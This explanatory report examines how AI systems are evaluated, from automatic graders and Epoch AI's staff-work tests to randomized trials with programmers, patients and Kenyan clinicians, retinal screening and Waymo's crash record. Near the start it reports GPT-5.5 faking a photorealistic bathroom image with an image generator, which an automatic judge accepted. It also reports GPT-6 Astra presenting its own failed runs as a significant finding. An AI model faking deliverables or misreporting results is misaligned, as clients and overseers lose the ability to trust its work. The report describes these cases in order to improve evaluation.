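| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automatic judge |
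|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's unacceptable projects, compared with at most about 3% of the earlier models'. In one project, the client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry, which current agents do poorly. An organisation that uses an automatic grader should therefore have people recheck a sample of its verdicts whenever the agent being graded changes, because a better agent may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

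Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that an agent could replace a freelancer. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews it along with two similar tests, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A real client may change her mind halfway through a project, and part of a designer's job is working out what she wants.

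### An employer tests its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried to include more of this context by testing models on its own staff's work. The idea came from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which one researcher tried to hand over his regular tasks to AI models. The models he tested in February 2026 failed all of them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in Epoch's latest round of tests met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. A manager choosing between them by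 the index would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.2, even though it did Epoch's work much better.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in the October round at 65%. Each score is the share of the requirements for a human employee that the model's work met, not a success rate. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, and anything less means that a manager would reject the work or send it back.

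The missing requirements may also be the hardest. In October, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The experiment had run without a technical fault, but an employee who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion. Finding such an error could take longer than running the experiment.

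The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard of a contractor, but not of an employee. On research tasks, Hong found that models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model grade its own drafts is risky.

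The October round of Epoch's test had only 11 tasks, in five areas (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. If the difference between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about eight points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain. Epoch also judges the work by its own standard, so its designers may mark down a chart that another organisation would publish.

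The choice of tasks also matters. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do raises the share of tasks they fail. "None on any task" is therefore a fair description of the test but not of all the work at Epoch.

### Asking the original researchers

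Research is especially hard to grade because there is no known answer to compare it with. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences and counted an acceptance as a success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is weak evidence. On two occasions, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the acceptances.

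Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written the paper grade the result. The agent could not have seen the findings in training or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the same question. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model differs from the data it was designed for.

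The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 for each question, plus money for computing. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

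The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original researchers gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agent had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. In the other, it tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no working signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

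Nguyen and his fellow grader knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. This is a good reason to doubt small differences in their scores, but it can hardly explain such clear rejections, especially since AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents can do research. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions when run in OpenAI's own scaffold, so the failures were probably not due only to Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw.

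The study also bears on whether agents would do acceptable work if they could revise it, a question METR left open. The agent could revise its drafts and repeatedly sent them to AI reviewers, but over fifteen rounds its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and did not rethink the experiments. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. When it stopped work, it had spent less than half of its $3,000 on each question.

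Revision can still help where the faults are easier to repair. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic improved the freelance projects, and an agent can learn fairly precisely what to change from a maintainer's complaint about verbose code. If a whole experiment rests on the wrong data, the agent may have to start again. The AI reviewers also listed such fatal flaws among many minor ones, without making clear which mattered most. We don't know how well they can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdict.

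Newer models have already overtaken the ones tested in this study and in METR's. Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger round with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may also be out of date by the time the results appear. New unpublished papers can supply questions for each generation of models, but every round also needs researchers who will spend days grading the answers.

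## Experiments with the people who use the system

The agents in the research tests worked alone, but more often a person decides what to ask an AI system, reads the answer and chooses what to do with it. To learn whether the agent saves clerks time or gets claimants the right money sooner, the benefits office manager has to compare people who have it with people who do not.

### Comparing like with like

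Suppose the manager lets her clerks use the agent whenever they like, then compares the letters they wrote with it and without it. Half of the week's 400 letters are easy and take 15 minutes each, and half are hard and take 45. The agent doesn't change how long either kind takes, but the clerks would rather trust it with easy letters, so they use it on 160 easy letters and 40 hard ones. Letters written with the agent take 21 minutes on average and the others take 39, so the manager wrongly concludes that the agent saves 18 minutes a letter.

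She could correct for this if somebody had recorded which letters were easy. But clerks may also choose based on things nobody records, such as how angry a letter sounds. Tossing a coin for each letter solves the problem because, over many letters, the two groups end up about the same in difficulty, tone and everything else.

The result also depends on what the comparison group does. If the clerks already have a good search tool for the rulebook and the trial takes it away from the comparison group, the agent's measured benefit will include the value of the search tool. A fair comparison is with what people would do without the system, which for a member of the public with a bad headache is usually a web search.

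*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines under five principles. One principle is internal validity, which is whether the AI system caused the difference between the groups. Random assignment helps establish this, but the trial can still fail to do so if people in the comparison group secretly use AI, the supplier updates the model halfway through, or more people drop out of one group than the other. Construct validity is whether the researchers measured what people care about, and external validity is whether the result holds for other people and tasks. The other two principles cover the strength of the statistics and whether outsiders can check the work.

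### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which the researchers ran for METR. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects had strict standards and typically about a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

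The programmers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so the answer could not affect how they defined the job. The researchers then measured how long each job took to finish. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and a programmer with AI can raise these counts by writing longer code or splitting one job into three.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts 38%.

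The evidence for the slowdown itself is weaker than its fame suggests. Kelly and colleagues want new causal claims to meet a significance threshold of 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 200 trials. METR's confidence interval implies that chance would produce its result about once in 36 trials. The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed is much stronger, because the 20% saving they estimated lies far outside the interval. An office that surveyed its clerks to find out whether an AI tool saved time could therefore mistake a slowdown for a saving.

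Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. Their participants knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Earlier experiments by other researchers, using short, self-contained exercises, found time savings of 21% and 56%. The tools have also changed. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models released later in 2025 needed far less guidance than the ones available at the start. The 19% slowdown is now a historical measurement of early-2025 tools used by experts.

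### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). With AI, tasks took returning programmers 18% less time (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and new programmers 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out AI having no effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the time saved.

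The main reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 on his own.

Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts 50 of them to four hours and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves him 30% overall. If he submits the 50 jobs that AI doesn't help with and only ten of those it does, a perfectly run randomized trial will find a saving of 10%. That figure is correct for the jobs he submitted, but it lacks external validity because he left out most of the jobs that AI speeds up.

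Some programmers also failed to finish jobs they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more serious problem, because it makes the two groups of jobs less comparable. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs in the no-AI group, eight that need two hours and two that need ten, for an average of 3.6 hours. If he abandons the two long ones, the average for the jobs he finishes is two hours. An AI tool that lets him finish a similar set of ten jobs in an average of 2.5 hours would then appear to slow him down by 25%, although it really saves him 31% of his time.

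METR also worried about having cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers less willing to do jobs without AI. Another concern was that some programmers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a job had taken.

Nobody can recover the missing jobs from the data, but TFD (2026) estimated how much they might matter in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The time saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on jobs that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The highest estimate for any one programmer was 25%. TFD then supposed that half of all jobs and programmers were missing and that they resembled the high end of the sample, which gave a saving of 20%. That assumption was deliberately generous. METR's survey counted programmers who had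 held back *some* jobs, which could be far fewer than half of all jobs, and METR thinks the problem affects a minority of both jobs and programmers. The true average for late 2025 could easily be more than 6%, but the trial gives little reason to believe the very large savings that some programmers report.

### Later attempts to measure programmers' work

Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI and varying which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to make the script as fast as the Opus 4.6 group made it in eight, so they worked 1.8 times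 as fast.

Nobody in this trial had to work without AI, and nobody could hold back the tasks that suited it best. But the result can't be compared with the 19% slowdown, because it measures how much better one model is than another, not how much either helps a person who would otherwise work without AI. This is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade, since its programmers would otherwise use the older model. The company should still be careful with the 1.8 figure, because it comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work AI models tend to do best.

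Other researchers have studied whole companies without random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It compares the change at firms that had just adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that had not. This is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, which would credit the tool with the effects of anything else that happened that year. But it still assumes that the two groups would have changed similarly without the tool, and early adopters may already have been speeding up.

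Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the extra code piled up at review, where a colleague checks each change. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. METR's trials would have missed part of this extra work because they counted the time a programmer spent revising a change after review, but not the reviewer's time.

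*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Their estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. That share is an informed judgment, because they could not compare Anthropic with a version of itself that did not use AI.

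### The public and medical chatbots

A person with a sudden headache can't test a chatbot's advice the way a programmer can run the code an AI model writes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when ordinary people ask chatbots for medical advice. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

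The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group relied on a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026, but the data come from autumn 2024 and all three models are now old.

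| Model | Right action, given the full scenario | Relevant condition, given the full scenario | Relevant condition, mentioned in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate in the mid-40s. All the groups chose the right action about 43% of the time, and the small differences between them could have been due to chance.

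Some of the loss occurred because participants gave the chatbots too little information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. Only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. Participants also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at choosing the correct ones. The chatbots made mistakes too. When two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

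The often-quoted fall from 95% to under 35% is in how often the condition was named correctly. A patient mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital, and on that question the models alone were right only 56% of the time, against at most 44% for the people using them. Even if every participant had described the symptoms perfectly and followed the chatbot's advice exactly, many would still have chosen wrongly. The participants were also acting, and someone who really has the headache may describe it better than someone reading about it, or may panic and describe it worse.

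Bean and colleagues also tested whether developers could replace the human participants with an AI model that played the patient and talked to the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Neither their results nor the chatbots' scores on medical exam questions predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong. Benchmarks such as τ-bench, in which an AI model plays an airline's customer, may therefore be a poor guide to how a system performs with real customers.

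Later tests of newer models have tended not to include users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) scored 11 models on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and found them poorly calibrated by default. With a short added instruction, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases, 9.8%, but had an unnecessary-care rate of 56.9%. Gemini Pro had an unnecessary-care rate of 14.6% but missed 63.7% of the cases that needed a professional. A health service choosing between them would need to know whether missed cases or unnecessary care has worse consequences. It would also need to know whether patients follow the advice, which these scores do not measure.

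Companies have reasonable objections to some of this testing. OpenAI responded to a critical study of ChatGPT Health by saying that the study had judged a single response, whereas people normally answer the chatbot's follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) supports the general point that a forced choice between fixed options and a natural message can give different failure rates. The objection does not apply to the study by Bean and colleagues, because participants could send as many messages as they liked.

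A model from late 2026 may well ask the questions that GPT-4o did not, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to how well people would do with it. Larger trials also lag behind new models. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search, and finished in July 2025, before any of this year's models came out.

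### Clinicians in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of clinics around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. It uses GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes as they type and alerts them when something looks wrong.

Michigan Public (2026) describes one alert. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, and she credits the tool with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says. If she is right, this family benefited greatly, but one success doesn't show how many other infants the tool sends to a specialist unnecessarily.

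*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by Robert Korom of Penda and colleagues, counted errors over about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study projected that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. Korom told TIME that Penda probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without it. That reaction is understandable, but the trial that followed needed clinics willing to have some clinicians work without the tool.

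Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomized clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learns something from an alert will remember it with the next patient. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

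Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The direction changed because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and under 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, the raw difference partly reflects differences between clinics. Randomizing the 9,000 patients individually would have evened out the mix, but the study randomized 103 clinicians, which left it uneven.

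The adjusted result is compatible with no benefit, since its interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

The trial's result is consistent with the earlier study, because most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. Suppose the tool prevents an error in 5% of visits, and one in 20 of those errors would have made the treatment fail within two weeks. The tool would then prevent 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well inside the trial's range and too few for the trial to detect.

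The trial did find better records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, while the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The investigators' press release, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), put this finding in its headline. The improvement is real, but the experts judged what clinicians had typed, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care patients receive.

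Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts rated 1,000 of the most serious alerts and found 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and disregarded it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was unjustified in 72% of cases. As with the chatbots in the British study, users did not act on a good deal of correct advice. Improving the model would do little to change this, but clearer alerts or better training for clinicians might.

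The tool also did not save time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups and may have been very slightly longer with AI. The tool cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so it may pay for itself if building and maintaining it costs little. Such a tool would suit an organisation that wants better records, but it would not shorten queues.

Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would in a poorly run clinic. But it might do worse in such a clinic if nobody has time to read the alerts. Three months is too short to show whether clinicians lose skill by relying on the tool, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues mention.

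### Who gains and who loses

These results are all averages, and an AI system's effect can depend heavily on who uses it. Becker and colleagues report that earlier studies of generative AI at work mostly found larger gains for less experienced people, which is one reason they chose to study experts.

Inexperienced users don't always benefit from a chatbot, as the British study of members of the public showed. Medical students did far better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without an AI model. Those with the model got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for the others. Students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a sensible answer. But the cases were also much rarer than those in the British study. One was granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation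 of the blood vessels, which 85% of students with the model identified and none of the others did. A chatbot helps more when the user could not have guessed the answer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from training.

Trials are often too small to show who benefits. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between groups of patients, but the trial included only 136 people over 55. At a failure rate of 2%, about three of them would have had a treatment failure, far too few to compare with other groups. The British study can't show whether the effect varies with language, because every participant had to speak English. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to state which people and settings a result covers, and by that standard neither trial supports a claim about patients who describe their symptoms in a second language.

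An average gain, like average accuracy, can hide worse results for some people. Suppose that in the benefits office's trial, clerks alone get the payment right for 90% of claimants in every group. With the agent, the figure rises to 95% for the 360 people a week who write in their first language and falls to 65% for the 40 who write in a second language. The overall figure rises to 92%, even though the second-language writers, one claimant in ten, are much more likely to get the wrong payment.

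Eight weeks of letters would include 320 from second-language writers, 160 in each half of the trial. This is enough to detect a loss of 25 points but not a loss of five, which would fall within the margin of error of about seven points. In general, comparing the gains of two equally large groups takes about four times as many people as estimating the average gain with the same precision. Each group supplies half the data, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again.

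Before she sees the results, the manager should also decide which groups to examine. If she checks 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold, she should expect one to look helped or harmed by chance alone.

Even a very large trial cannot show how many people the agent harms. Suppose 60% of claimants get the right payment with the agent and 50% without it. The agent may have helped 10% of claimants and harmed none, or helped 50% and harmed 40%. The trial's figures would be the same in both cases, because nobody sees what would have happened to a claimant in the other group. The office can partly address this by having the agent and a clerk answer the same letter and comparing their replies. But it can send only one reply, so it will never know whether the claimant would have understood the other.

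## Two technologies followed from demonstration to routine use

The trials with patients and clinicians ran for a few months each, which is too short to show what happens when a system becomes part of ordinary work. The public has used two older AI technologies, driverless taxis and screening for diabetic eye disease, for years. Their records let us compare the predictions from each stage of testing with what happened next.

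### Reading photographs of the eye

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, systematic screening prevents 95% of the resulting vision loss, but many people aren't screened because specialists are scarce, doctors don't refer them, or they don't attend. A nurse can photograph the retina in an ordinary clinic. If software could read the photograph, only patients with signs of disease would need to see a specialist.

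Researchers judge such software mainly by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. In 2008, Michael Abràmoff of the University of Iowa and his colleagues tested a program with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 64%, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases*. At that specificity, the program would have sent more than a third of patients without the disease to a specialist.

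In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google did much better with deep learning, which trains a large neural network on labelled examples. They trained the network on 128,175 images and tested it on two collections, one of 9,963 images from 4,997 patients and the other of 1,748 images from 874 patients. A panel of at least seven ophthalmologists decided by majority which images showed disease that needed a referral. *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* reports a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% on the first collection, and 87.0% and 98.5% on the second.

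This large repeated evaluation used existing photographs, so it could not measure how often a busy nurse would fail to take a usable one.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, moved testing into primary care offices, where staff with little training took the images. They tested IDx-DR, made by a company that employed some of the research team. For 900 patients, *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports a sensitivity of 87.2%, a specificity of 90.7%, and usable images for 96.1%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

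Sensitivity in the clinics was close to what Google had found with stored photographs, but specificity was lower. IDx-DR wrongly flagged 9.3% of healthy patients, about five times the rate in Google's larger collection. Some of the difference may not be due to the clinics, because the systems differed and Gulshan and colleagues had chosen a threshold that favoured specificity.

The difference affects how many healthy people are referred to specialists. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease and every photograph is usable. IDx-DR would find 87 of them, miss 13, and wrongly flag 84 of the 900 healthy patients, so almost half the people it referred would be healthy. At a specificity of 98.1%, it would wrongly flag only 17.

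### Eleven clinics in Thailand

According to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*, Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those patients every year. In 2019, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared Google's algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. The algorithm found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the graders, though its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% compared with 98%.

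Those 25,326 images were all clear enough to grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using Google's system. Many photographs were too poor for the system to read, and slow internet connections delayed screening. The researchers found that clinic conditions affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. The comparison with human graders could not have predicted this, because it excluded photographs that were too poor to grade.

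Unusable photographs can undo much of the benefit even if the software never misreads a clear one. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, a tenth of whom have the disease. It refers everyone whose photograph is unusable and screens the rest as accurately as IDx-DR. If 96.1% of patients have usable photographs, the clinic refers about 203 people. If only 80% do, it refers about 337, so specialists have two thirds more patients to see. The published sensitivity and specificity would be the same in both cases.

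Google's system still read usable images well. Between December 2018 and March 2020, Thai clinics screened 7,940 patients for a prospective study in which regional specialists checked every image. The system identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. Of the 7,651 eligible patients, 31.5% received a referral, including people with ungradable images or poor vision. A health service needs this overall referral rate to plan its specialists' workload, and tests that use only clear photographs can't provide it.

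### From accuracy to payment

Later research has addressed more of the questions a health service would ask. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a test of a rival system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme. Because the episodes were consecutive, nobody could leave out difficult cases. EyeArt detected 95.7% of the cases that needed a referral.

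The same paper reports on ACCESS, a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, in which AI screening raised the share who completed their eye exam to 100%. This may matter more than a few points of sensitivity, since even a perfect specialist cannot find disease in someone who is never examined. But an exam protects a patient's sight only if any disease it finds is then treated. Another randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity*, found that specialists got through more work when a clinic used the AI system.

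These results apply to particular versions and cameras. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study of a cheaper version of IDx-DR with a handheld camera at eight American primary care sites. This version takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast, and captures less of the retina, so the maker paid for a new study instead of relying on the 2018 figures. Rivals have also had to pay for their own studies. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a competing system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in all.

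National reimbursement in the United States began in 2021, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. By 2026, the maker of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, was reporting use in more than 1,000 American clinics. The company also accepts contractual liability for the diagnosis, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This may persuade doctors who would otherwise hesitate to rely on the software.

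A count of clinics is weak evidence of routine use, especially when it comes from the seller. A clinic that screens 20 patients a week counts the same as one that never uses its camera. The number of screenings that insurers pay for each year would be a much better measure of routine use.

### Why 275 million miles

Tests on stored photographs cannot prove that a driverless taxi is safe. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and covered 74,000 miles there that year without a human driver. A single safe trip was a good demonstration, but it could not show whether the car was safer than a human driver, because most trips with human drivers also end safely.

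In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had worked out how much driving it would take to show that such cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives for the calculation. By the rule of three, a fleet that drives n miles without a death can claim with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below about 3/n. Setting this equal to the human rate gives

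n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that developers could not drive enough miles to demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars before releasing them, and that test-driving alone would never provide sufficient evidence on deaths and injuries. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12 and a half years to drive the roughly 275 million miles required if nobody died. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

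Showing that the cars are better than human drivers, not just as good, takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take five billion miles, but objects that such models assume a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which is based on the probability of seeing no deaths at all.

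Kalra and Paddock were right that deployment would come before the evidence was complete. Waymo had driven a tiny fraction of 275 million miles when it opened to the public. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company reached that total in about six years because it built a fleet of thousands, and passengers and other road users bore whatever risk there was while the evidence accumulated.

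The 275-million-mile figure applies only if nobody has died, and it is based on a national average that includes rural roads and freeways, so reaching it is not conclusive. Waymo says it still has too few miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes in the places where it operates.

### Waymo's crash record

Less serious crashes are more common, so they take fewer miles to compare. Waymo publishes these figures for its 271.3 million miles.

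| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The human figures come from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo does not adjust the airbag and serious-injury figures this way, so its advantage does not depend on the adjustment.

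Waymo is judging its own product, so an outside analysis is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

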